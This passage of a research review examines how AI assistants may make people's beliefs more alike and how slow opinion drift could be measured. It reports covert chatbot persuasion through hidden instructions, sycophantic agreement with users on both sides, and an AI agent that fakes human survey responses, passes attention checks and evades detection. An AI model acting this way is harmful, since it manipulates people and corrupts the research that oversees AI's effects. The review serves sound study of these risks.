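Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of *n* people's estimates is then only as reliable as the average of a smaller number of independent estimates:

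*effective number* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The formula comes from the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If each person's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent errors has variance *v*/*n*. When the errors are correlated, each pair of people adds to this variance, which becomes *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number is the number of independent people whose average would have the same variance.

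With 1,000 people and an *r* of 0.1, it is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10.

| People | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.1 a million people are hardly more reliable than 1,000.

Suppose 1,000 residents estimate how much the proposed traffic charge would reduce traffic. Without AI, their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the error in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points (10 / √1,000). With AI, the standard deviation of each resident's error falls to 6 points, but *r* rises to 0.5 because half of the variance comes from an AI error they all share. Their average is then about as accurate as the average of two independent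 estimates, and its error has a standard deviation of 4.2 points (6 / √2). That is about 13 times as large as without AI, even though the typical resident's own estimate is more accurate.

Independence also makes it more likely that someone will notice a mistake and object. Suppose ten councillors each answer yes-or-no questions about the charge and are independently right 70% of the time. All ten will be wrong together on about six questions in a million (0.3¹⁰). If they all copy an AI that is right 95% of the time, their average accuracy rises by 25 points, but they are all wrong together on one question in 20.

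If one councillor keeps working without the AI, average accuracy falls slightly, from 95% to 92.5%, but the chance that everyone is wrong falls from 5% to 1.5% (0.05 × 0.3). The 1.5% figure assumes that the AI doesn't tend to make mistakes on questions that people also find unusually hard. The other nine might ignore a dissenter, but without one they would have no reason to recheck their answer.

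Testing the AI centrally doesn't remove the need for independent checks. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues that developers can't easily know whether an AI system for identifying misinformation is reliable unless they have a separate way of telling which claims are false.

People's errors were never fully independent, because people read the same textbooks and newspapers. Matthews cites research from the mid-1960s in which 90% of American televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three network newscasts. AI is harmful in this respect only if it makes errors more correlated than the sources it replaces did. It probably does compared with the mixture of websites that people used ten years ago, but it might not compared with television in 1965. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues described earlier also favoured specialised sources over one general AI.

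Direct evidence that AI makes people's views more alike is still limited. The study of ChatGPT conversations described earlier found some signs, though inconsistent, that users' ideas became less varied. Matz, Horton and Goethals compared 110,000 real choices by 1,000 US social media users with the choices an AI agent would make for them. The agents chose more popular options than the users did, even when the researchers had personalised the agents. Because the agents were choosing on people's behalf, these results don't show that anyone's opinions changed. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems could also narrow the range of issues people think about, because the easiest information to reach also influences which issues seem important.

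### Knowledge that nobody looks for

People may also stop using information that AI systems leave out. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes this as knowledge collapse, a gradual narrowing of both the information available to people and their sense of what is worth looking for. A document can survive in an archive and still have no influence if everyone thinks it is too much trouble to go and read it.

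Peterson's simulation represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. Each person can pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample that comes only from the middle, or do nothing. People judge the options by how much earlier samples of each kind improved public knowledge, which the simulation estimates from the 100 most recent samples. If everyone neglects the tails, rare knowledge becomes more valuable, so some people have a reason to seek it again.

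This correction is often too weak. Peterson measures how far public knowledge is from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full samples, 0.22 when they are 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they are 50% cheaper.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. The AI samples leave out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which on a normal bell curve would be about 45% of all knowledge. When Peterson moved the cutoff to two standard deviations, which would leave out about 5%, the effect was minimal. Knowledge also keeps narrowing only if each new generation assumes that what the public currently knows is the full range of knowledge. Otherwise, people lose some rare knowledge but the loss doesn't get worse. AIs that summarise other AIs' summaries could also act as generations and have the same effect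 within days.

Peterson is therefore more concerned about incomplete answers than false ones. If someone asks what causes inflation and a chatbot answers "monetary policy", the answer omits other schools of economic thought, even though it isn't invented. Peterson suggests that for every hundred people who read a summary of a book, somebody should read the book itself and report what the summary distorted. That reader would have the same role as the councillor who works alone.

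A newer model is about effort rather than rare knowledge. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a 2026 working paper, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar assume that solving a particular problem also adds a little to what everyone knows. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult case helps the patient and may also improve medical understanding. If AI diagnoses the patient, the doctor makes less effort and the shared benefit shrinks. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to a simple equation:

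*next year's knowledge* = (1 − *δ*) × *this year's knowledge* + *λ* × *effort*

Here *δ* is the share of shared knowledge lost each year, and *λ* is how much each unit of effort adds. As an invented example, suppose a tenth is lost each year and people's effort adds 8 points a year. Knowledge settles at 80 points, where gains and losses balance. If AI leads people to halve their effort, knowledge falls toward 40 points but is still at about 64 after five years. The AI's benefits would be obvious immediately, well before much of the loss of knowledge had happened.

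The full model can also have a tipping point. Knowledge of a particular case is useful only to someone with enough general knowledge to interpret it, so as general knowledge declines, people have less reason to learn, and general knowledge declines further. An MIT summary describes a "sweet spot" in which moderately accurate AI leaves people better off but very accurate AI makes them worse off. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes another model, in which people choose between making an effort and using an AI whose benefit declines with use. They can end up worse off than before AI existed.

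Kallel and El Louadi stress that collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply when AI improves, and nobody has measured whether they do. Professional standards or curiosity might keep doctors learning anyway. The model also assumes that AI can't add to general knowledge, which already looks doubtful in fields where AI does research. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so no older people pass on what they know. Peterson's simulation is open to a similar objection, because a new generation with good teachers would not mistake current public knowledge for everything there is to know.

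### Fewer questions asked in public

The best evidence that a shared source of information is declining comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms, including those in regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. This comparison makes a worldwide fall in interest in programming an unlikely explanation. The decline has continued since.

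A programmer who gets an answer from ChatGPT may be better off, but the next person with the same problem can't read the exchange, and nobody can correct it. But programmers may still be working through problems as carefully as before in private chats or company wikis, in which case the knowledge has moved rather than disappeared. Kallel and El Louadi also note that people could spend the time saved on harder problems and publish the results. If they did this on a large scale, the central argument of the effort model would fail.

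Wikipedia presents a similar difficulty. Google's AI summaries seem to reduce visits to it, as mentioned earlier, but losing readers doesn't directly change its articles. The loss would do harm if it led to fewer volunteers, and visitor numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether that is happening.

Online communities have other problems too, some of which AI makes worse. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports a survey and interviews in which more than half of respondents preferred to avoid AI-generated material in posts. They worried it would make people less willing to take part. One interviewee said AI helps find duplicate and poor posts but also floods moderators with questionable new ones. Moderators are often unpaid and were prone to burnout even without AI, so it is hard to say how much of any community's decline is due to AI.

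### What separates learning from being steered

Whether someone has learned something depends partly on how they reached their new belief. A resident who comes to support a traffic charge after comparing results from several cities has learned something. If a chatbot persuades the resident by leaving out every city where a charge failed, it has steered them, even if the charge is a good idea.

One way to test whether a shift in belief helps truth-seeking is to ask whether people would have believed the opposite if the AI had told them the opposite. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, people followed a chatbot's wrong answers almost as often as its correct ones, so by this test, even most of those who ended up with the right answer had learned little.

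People who have learned something should also be able to use it without help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that talking to an AI made people believe less misinformation but did not give them a lasting ability to recognise it. Relying on the AI may be enough for someone who wants to settle one question, just as a patient can follow a doctor's advice without learning medicine, but it is a problem if people lose access to a reliable AI or if the one they use becomes less reliable.

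Another possible test is whether the influence survives once people know how it works. When researchers showed people a chatbot's instructions to persuade, its effect fell by half, which suggests that part of that effect had depended on concealment. But warnings about political bias also made people resist accurate corrections about economics, so a drop in influence after disclosure doesn't prove that the influence was harmful.

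These tests are hardest to apply to questions such as whether the city should charge drivers, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what is fair. Researchers have no established correct answer to check beliefs against, so they need another standard for judging a change of mind.

### Comparing chatbots with citizens' discussions

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens and give them balanced briefings. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree, then answer the survey again. The change in their average opinion is an estimate of how public opinion would change if people had time to consider the issues. People who disagree about a policy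 might still accept this process as a fair way to change someone's mind.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half concerned how AI chatbots should behave, and the others covered taxes, benefits, voting and climate policy. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 groups of proposals and one of six chatbots, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with the chatbot and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers presented the chatbot as a discussion partner and did not tell it to persuade anyone. Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the participants who discussed the proposals said their views had changed.

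Proposals that gained more support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain more support after the conversations with chatbots. If there were no real connection, an association at least this strong would appear about 2% of the time for the general policy questions and 1% for those about chatbots. Conversations about travel showed no such association. This is evidence that chatbots that aren't trying to persuade often move people in the same direction as informed discussion would, though not necessarily on every question.

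The six chatbots had very similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others. This similarity is reassuring if the shared direction is right, but it also means that people who switch between these chatbots may not get the independent second opinion they expect.

Unlike the deliberative polls, the conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. On the general policy questions, the gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the polls, but did not change significantly after the conversations. The overall spread of opinions rose slightly, but not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible reason but did not test it. This result is some evidence against Matthews's prediction that chatbots will draw people together, at least when people use them to discuss policies rather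 than check facts.

A serious objection to the standard is that it compares results, while people accept deliberative polls because participants hear both sides and weigh the reasons. A chatbot could move people in the same direction by flattering them or leaving out counterarguments and still score well. The researchers acknowledge that similar changes in opinion don't imply similar causes.

The standard could also miss errors that experts share. Experts select the information in the briefings, and chatbots learn from much of the same expert writing. If the experts are wrong, the briefings and the chatbots may lead people to the same mistake, and their agreement would count as a good sign on the benchmark. A chatbot's helpful influence can also look harmful when the chatbot has better information than the poll did. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and many other issues because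 the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

A consistent slant could also go undetected, because the comparison tests only whether the proposals with larger gains in one study tend to have larger gains in the other. If every chatbot added an extra half-point of support to all 65 proposals, the association would not change. Researchers could look for such a slant by also comparing the size of the changes, but a ten-minute chat and a full deliberative poll may produce changes of different sizes for reasons unrelated to slant.

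Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls. They see the benchmark as a way to find questions that need a closer look, particularly those where a chatbot moves people in the opposite direction from a poll and the change would benefit the chatbot's developer.

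## Why gradual belief change is hard to detect

Researchers have to notice a shift in belief before anyone can respond to it, whether the shift does good or harm. Detection means showing that opinion has changed, and attribution means showing that AI caused the change. Larger surveys make detection easier but do little for attribution.

### A drift too small to see in a month

Suppose support for the city's traffic charge rises by 0.01 standard deviations (SD) a month, or 0.2 points on the 0-to-100 scale, where the SD is 20. Every month the local university surveys a new random sample of 1,000 residents. Because each sample contains different people, the averages differ a little by chance. The typical size of these chance differences, called the standard error, is √(2/*n*) SD for two surveys of *n* people each, or about 0.045 SD when *n* is 1,000. A month's rise is less than a quarter of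 that, so the later survey will show support falling about 41% of the time.

After a year the drift has reached 0.12 SD, or 2.4 points. Two surveys of 3,000 people each, taken a year apart, would almost certainly detect it, because the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.026 SD. After five years the drift is 0.6 SD, or 12 points. If opinions follow a bell curve and the city started evenly split, 73% of residents are now above the midpoint.

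By then the university knows that opinion has changed, but its surveys don't show whether AI caused the change. Residents may have changed their minds because of their AI assistants, the local paper's series on air pollution or the price of petrol. Or perhaps nobody changed their mind, and younger people moved into the city while older ones left. Surveying 300,000 people would measure the shift more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

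### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment can attribute a difference to AI because chance decides who is exposed, but it needs enough people to detect the difference. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. By the usual standard, they count an effect as detected when their estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary by chance, so a true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only about half the time. To pass 80% of the time, it has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting the effect *d*, in SDs, equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives:

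*people per group* = 15.7 / *d*²

An effect half as large therefore needs four times as many people.

Measuring each person's opinion beforehand reduces the number of people a study needs. Most people who liked basic income in June still like it in September, so researchers can use the earlier answers to remove much of the variation between people that the experiment didn't cause. If the earlier and later answers correlate at *r*, the study needs only 1 − *r*² times as many people. With a correlation of 0.85, that is 28% as many.

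| Effect to detect | People per group, no earlier measurement | People per group, earlier measurement with a correlation of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (one overt conversation about basic income) | 120 | 34 |
| 0.12 SD (a year of the city's drift) | 1,100 | 300 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 1,700 |
| 0.034 SD (eight weeks of covert persuasion) | 13,600 | 3,800 |
| 0.01 SD (a month of the city's drift) | 157,000 | 44,000 |

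The eight-week field experiment compared 1,154 people in the covert group with 1,412 others, far fewer than 3,800 per group. Kalla and colleagues reduced the standard error to 0.018 SD by adjusting for six earlier measurements of each person's view on basic income. They made no such adjustment in their side experiment on social media, which had a standard error of 0.037 SD despite including more people.

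The main experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or more (0.018 × 2.8), and the effect it found was smaller, at 0.034 SD. If the true effect is exactly 0.034 SD, a repeat of the same size would pass the usual significance test slightly less than half the time. It would pass the more lenient preregistered test, which looks only for movement towards the chatbot's side, about 60% of the time.

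Low power also makes the estimates that pass the test too large. Even under the lenient test, any estimate below about 0.03 SD would have failed, so the experiment could have detected a true effect of 0.01 SD only by overstating it about threefold.

### Why the cause is harder to find

Outside experiments, people choose whether to use AI. Suppose residents who use assistants rate the traffic charge at 56 on average, and non-users rate it at 47. The users are probably younger, and younger people may own fewer cars, so much of the gap could have existed before anyone had an assistant. Researchers can adjust for age and car ownership, but not for differences they didn't measure.

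Following the same people over time controls for differences between them that stay constant, but not for events that change both their AI use and their opinions. A resident who takes a job in the city centre might start using an AI assistant at work and sell their car in the same month, and no longer owning a car could change their opinions about driving.

People also choose whether to join a study. Fewer than one in a thousand voters invited to the field experiment enrolled. Registered Republicans made up 31% of voters in the three states but 17% of those who completed the final survey. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair among those who joined, but people who ignored the emailed invitation might have reacted differently.

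Influence can also reach people who never use AI. Suppose half of a city's residents use AI assistants, which shift their beliefs by 0.12 SD. The other half talk to these users and read a local paper whose reporters use the same assistants, so their beliefs shift by 0.08 SD in the same direction. The average shift across the city is 0.10 SD, but comparing users with non-users gives a difference of only 0.04 SD. If the influence spread to everyone equally, there would be no difference between the groups.

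Experiments have a similar problem. In the field experiment, the control group used the same chatbot without the hidden instruction, so the comparison measured only the instruction's effect. If the underlying models already leaned one way on basic income, that slant reached both groups and the experiment couldn't have detected it.

#### Systems that change during the study

A year-long study may also begin with one AI system and end with another. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Some questions had answers that shouldn't depend on the news, so a change in those answers probably meant that the company had changed the model. The researchers found both gradual drifts and sudden shifts. Some coincided with announced updates,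 and others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild, but they persisted across questions.

Successive versions of a model don't necessarily change in the same direction. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measures how consistently models respond to matched requests from opposite political sides. GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 43.0%, and GPT-5.5 scored 57.2%. A survey that asks people how long they have used ChatGPT therefore combines exposure to several models that treat politics differently.

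Two users of the same version may also receive different slants. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk and then asked about one of five topics. On abortion, GPT agreed with users on both sides. Claude answered 35% of the time when the user was strongly conservative and hardly ever otherwise. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberals and conservatives, but Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives. According to Timoneda, a score for average bias would have missed this change. Researchers may therefore not know what an assistant told someone even if they know which version that person used.

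An unannounced change can affect even a randomised experiment, as research on Facebook shows. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election campaign in which some Facebook users had a feed ordered by time of posting, while a control group kept the usual algorithm. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the control group's feed, which suggested that the algorithm limited misinformation.

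But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment, aimed at making untrustworthy news less visible after the election. In a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during this period. Some of the 40.9% may therefore reflect the emergency changes rather than the usual algorithm. They can't say how much, partly because the exact timing and effects of most of the changes are not public.

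#### Other trends and too many beliefs

Opinion also changes for reasons unrelated to AI systems' answers. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and another 1,500 in the summer of 2023. They asked whether it was acceptable to use AI in decisions such as medical diagnosis and hiring. The share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%.

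The surveys showed a change but not its cause. Over the same period, the share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI tripled, and members of parliament raised the subject much more often. People may have reacted to the news, to the political debate or to trying a chatbot themselves. Drift is a harder case than this one. ChatGPT's release date divides the surveys into before and after, but a slant that builds up gradually over many versions of many systems has no such date.

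Finally, nobody knows in advance which beliefs an unintended slant will move, so researchers have to track many. If they track 100 beliefs and none has changed, about five will still seem to have shifted at the usual 5% threshold. Dividing that threshold by 100 guards against these false alarms, but it raises the 15.7 in the sample-size rule to about 37, so the study needs 2.4 times as many people.

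Surveys that track only a few beliefs may miss the ones that change. In the side experiment about social media, for example, a survey that asked only about banning children from it would have found no effect.

### When the measurements are faulty

Measuring change requires a record of what people thought before. Asking them what they used to think is unreliable because their memory of an opinion changes along with the opinion. In the 2023 autocomplete experiment, comparing people's current opinions with their recalled ones would have shown a change of only about 0.06 SD, less than a third of the actual change.

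An earlier survey helps detect a change in belief only if the questions and answers still mean the same thing. Baumann and colleagues began both surveys with the same definition of AI, including examples such as Siri, Alexa and self-driving cars. They accept that people's idea of AI may have changed anyway, so some of the rise from 23% to 30% could come from people judging a different technology.

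The meaning of the points on a scale can also shift. A resident might answer 70 to mean "more in favour of the charge than most people I know". If they and everyone they know become keener, they will still answer 70. A survey of people who all used the scale this way would show no drift, however far opinion had moved.

### When AI answers the survey

Researchers also increasingly have to ask whether a survey response came from a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that takes online surveys by itself. It keeps to an invented age, income and education, remembers its earlier answers, and types one key at a time with plausible mistakes. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that would have exposed it because few people can do them, such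 as quoting the US Constitution word for word.

Westwood then told the agent to favour one party. On a question about the 2028 presidential election, its support for the Republican candidate was 38% without this instruction, 97% when told to favour Republicans and 1% when told to favour Democrats. The party membership it reported hardly changed. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, 10 to 52 such responses would have been enough to change which candidate led.

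Westwood's agent showed that contamination was possible, but not that it was common. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than lasting on a platform that checks identities and follows accounts over time. They also criticise Westwood for not releasing the agent's code. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

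Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably written by AI. The study flagged about 16% of 400 responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, long a popular source of research participants. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outside researchers examine its detection tool.

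Later research without that limitation found more suspicious responses. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave their tests to 211 people in person to measure how often real people fail. Only 2.4% failed any of the five best tests. Across seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, though the Prolific figure was not clearly different from the in-person result. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in answers they had looked up, so these figures don't directly estimate the number of AI agents.

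Cost still gives some protection against fake survey responses. Experts who didn't know the detection tests designed six agents to evade detection, and all six were caught. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests, was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, and the survey paid only $1. However, *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) found that agents using freely available software on their own computer could complete a survey for the price of the electricity. These agents had no special training to avoid detection, and their written answers differed clearly from people's. Agents that evade detection will probably soon be cheap enough to make a profit, so the current number of fake responses is a poor guide to future surveys.

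Surveys that anyone can open from a link are especially exposed to AI-generated responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey whose researchers expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks and 2,334 a week later, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them.

A growing share of AI responses is worse for studying drift than a constant share, because it can look like a change in opinion. Suppose AI agents' answers to a question average 1 SD higher than people's, and the agents' share of responses grows from 2% to 8% in a year. The survey average rises by 0.06 SD, half the city's yearly drift, even though no person has changed their mind. If the agents run on the same models as popular chatbots, this false shift will probably go in the direction of the chatbots' slant, just as a real shift caused by chatbots would.

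Zhang and colleagues found such a distortion when they asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among those that passed. MTurk's average was well above the average for people tested in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the suspicious responses.

AI-generated survey responses can also make people's beliefs appear to converge. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, note that AI output varies much less than people's, and suggest treating a loss of variety as a warning that AI agents are answering a survey. But variety would also fall if people's beliefs really were becoming more alike, so researchers would have to rule out one explanation before accepting the other.

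Respondents who are verified as human can still ask a chatbot for help with their answers. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with such a question, though not all of them were necessarily using AI. Aung (2026), in *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses*, points out that surveys rely on people answering from their own knowledge and beliefs. If a resident asks an assistant whether traffic charges work and enters its answer, the survey records the assistant's answer, whether or not the resident believes it.

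### What a null result can rule out

A study that finds no significant effect can rule out only effects larger than the upper end of its confidence interval. In the field experiment that upper end was 0.069 SD, which is good evidence that a few covert remarks did not move people by 0.1 SD, let alone by the 0.36 SD of an overt conversation. None of the seven weekly surveys showed a significant effect, but each could easily have missed an effect of 0.03 SD.

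The experiment also could not have ruled out a drift as slow as the city's. At 0.01 SD a month, opinion would move by about 0.018 SD in eight weeks, roughly the size of the experiment's standard error. Even with its more lenient test, the experiment would have missed a shift that small about three times in four. If people moved by 0.069 SD every eight weeks, the top of the interval, and none of it faded, they would move by 0.45 SD in a year. Fading makes a shift that large unlikely, but the experiment was too short to rule it out.

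Comparing the averages of two population surveys shows only the net change in opinion. If two surveys of 3,000 people, taken a year apart, have the same average, the net change was probably no more than 0.05 SD in either direction. But AI may still have moved opinion by 0.12 SD while something else moved it back. An unchanged average could also hide two groups moving apart, which might happen if chatbots agree with users on both sides, as GPT did on abortion in Timoneda's test.

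How reassuring a null result is depends on whether the study could have detected the smallest effect that would matter. In a close referendum, a shift of 0.05 SD could matter, because it would turn an even split into about 52% to 48%. For slow drift, study length is often a bigger obstacle than sample size. By the sample-size rule, an experiment with about 1,100 people in each group could detect a shift of 0.12 SD. But to test for a drift of that size per year, researchers would have to keep the two groups' exposure to AI different for the whole year.

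## Study designs that could measure the shift

At least five designs could link AI to a change in belief. They differ mainly in whether people get a particular AI by random assignment, by a company's or government's decision, or by their own choice.

| Design | What differs | What it estimates | Error it removes | Error it leaves | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long trial of slant | The side an assistant's answers favour | The effect of that slant | Users choosing their own assistant | Slant that every version shares | A university with its own chatbot, or an AI company |
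| Trial of access | Whether people can use assistants | The effect of having AI at all | The lack of a comparison group without AI | Other habits that change along with AI use | A university |
| Group kept on an older model | The model version | The effect of newer versions | Self-selection, and news that reaches both groups | Slant that old and new versions share | Only the company |
| Natural experiment | Whether a service has reached a place | The effect on the whole place, including non-users | Stable differences between places, and national trends | Local events at the same time | Anyone with local opinion data |
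| Survey with donated chat logs | The answers each person received | Whether people with more slanted answers moved further | Faulty memory of AI use | People's reasons for asking | A university or survey institute |

### Changing the side an assistant favours

In the eight-week field experiment, the chatbot could mention basic income only in passing. To test an ordinary slant, researchers would let participants choose the subjects and change only the answers. If participants asked about traffic charges, for example, the assistant would give more space to the evidence in favour in one randomly assigned group and to the evidence against in another. The trial would need to last a year or more, with another survey some months after the slant ended.

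A trial needs fewer people if it gives two groups AI answers slanted in opposite directions. If each slant moves opinion by 0.05 SD, the groups end up 0.1 SD apart, so the trial needs only a quarter as many people per group as one comparing a single slant with balanced answers. But without a third group that gets balanced answers, the researchers can't tell whether both slants worked or only one.

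Giving a chatbot opposite instructions doesn't guarantee that its answers will be equally slanted in each direction. With the first draft of Kalla and colleagues' hidden instruction, the chatbot raised basic income in 8 of 40 test conversations when arguing for it and in 2 of 40 when arguing against it. They revised the wording until the rates were 30% and 23%, but the gap widened again once real participants used the chatbot. Researchers therefore need to score the answers people receive as well as check the instructions.

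Removing a slant may be more informative than adding one, because it would measure the effect of the slant people already encounter. Researchers could randomly assign people to use an ordinary assistant or a version corrected to be more balanced. The researchers would have to decide what counts as balanced, and critics who disagreed with that decision would also reject the result.

Participants also influence people outside their group. Researchers could capture some of this spread by assigning everyone in a workplace to the same version of the assistant. But colleagues tend to resemble each other, so each additional colleague adds less information. With 200 people per workplace and a correlation of 0.01 between colleagues' opinions, the trial would need about three times as many people as one that assigned people individually (1 + 199 × 0.01).

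### Giving and withdrawing access

A recent study of personalised assistants shows why a comparison group without AI matters. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a language model about relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The model received summaries of earlier conversations in one group, information from a participant survey in another, and neither in the third. All three groups felt closer to the model with each session and rated it more competent and useful, and they changed at about the same rate.

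The researchers attribute these changes to repeated exposure. But since every group used AI, the ratings could also have risen because people had grown used to the questions or were thinking about their relationships every day. This problem would be bigger in a year-long study of belief, because a year of news would also affect every group.

Researchers can have some existing AI users stop using it and compare them with users who continue. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or, in the control group, one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites and checked each ChatGPT account for new messages from any device. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD. The study did not measure beliefs about the world, but researchers could use the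 same design to do so.

Studies that measure the shift by asking people to give up AI would face the same practical problems as the experiment that paid one group to stay off it for 14 days. In that group 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, perhaps because the 14-day group could earn $80 for staying off AI and the control group less than $6. If the people who drop out hold different opinions from those who stay, the groups are no longer comparable. Of those in the 14-day group who finished, 81% had fully complied. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most were probably missing.

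Results about belief would also be harder to interpret than results about loneliness. Some participants turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. If their opinion of a traffic charge changed too, it might be because of what those people told them. A short break from AI would also reverse only the part of a long shift in belief that fades quickly. Giving AI to people who have never used it avoids that problem, but Zhao and colleagues point out that such people are becoming scarce.

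Another option is to pay people to change assistants. According to The Dominion Post, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid some regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN in September 2020 and used news quizzes to check that they did. Those who switched were five percentage points more likely than the others to believe that people suffer from long COVID. Researchers could similarly pay ChatGPT users to use Grok for six months, or the reverse. This would measure the difference between two real products, but it would miss any slant they share.

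### Older models, new arrivals and bans

An AI company could keep a random group of users on today's model for a year or two while everyone else moved to newer ones. Regular surveys of both groups would show the combined effect of all the updates. The company would also have to freeze the older model's system prompt and search settings, and publish the date of every change to the newer models, which Meta mostly failed to do in the Facebook experiment described earlier. People stuck with an outdated model may leave for a rival, which would make the groups less comparable.

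Without a company's help, researchers can look for cases where a slanted source reached some places before others. The best-known example is the spread of Fox News, a conservative television channel, which DellaVigna and Kaplan studied in 9,256 American towns in *The Fox News Effect* (2007). The channel began in October 1996, and cable companies in neighbouring towns added it in different years. By November 2000 it had reached 20% of the towns.

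"The Fox News Effect," a 2007 paper by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, used a difference-in-differences design. It compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without Fox News. For example, if the share rose by 4 points in towns with the channel and by 3.5 points elsewhere, the estimated effect would be half a point. Because the method compares changes, the result isn't distorted if some towns had always been more Republican or if the whole country swung toward one party. It does assume that, without Fox News, the share would have changed by the same amount in both sets of towns.

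DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. To test their assumption, they made the same comparison for 1988–1992 and 1992–1996, before the channel existed, and found no difference. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which fits the idea that competing sources limit influence. An earlier draft found no effect, so estimates this small may depend heavily on the data and methods.

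The estimate of the effect per viewer is much less certain. Fox News persuaded 3–8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican if the audience includes anyone who recalled watching in the past week, and 11–28% if it includes only those whose diaries recorded at least half an hour of viewing. Studies of AI will have the same problem unless they measure exposure well.

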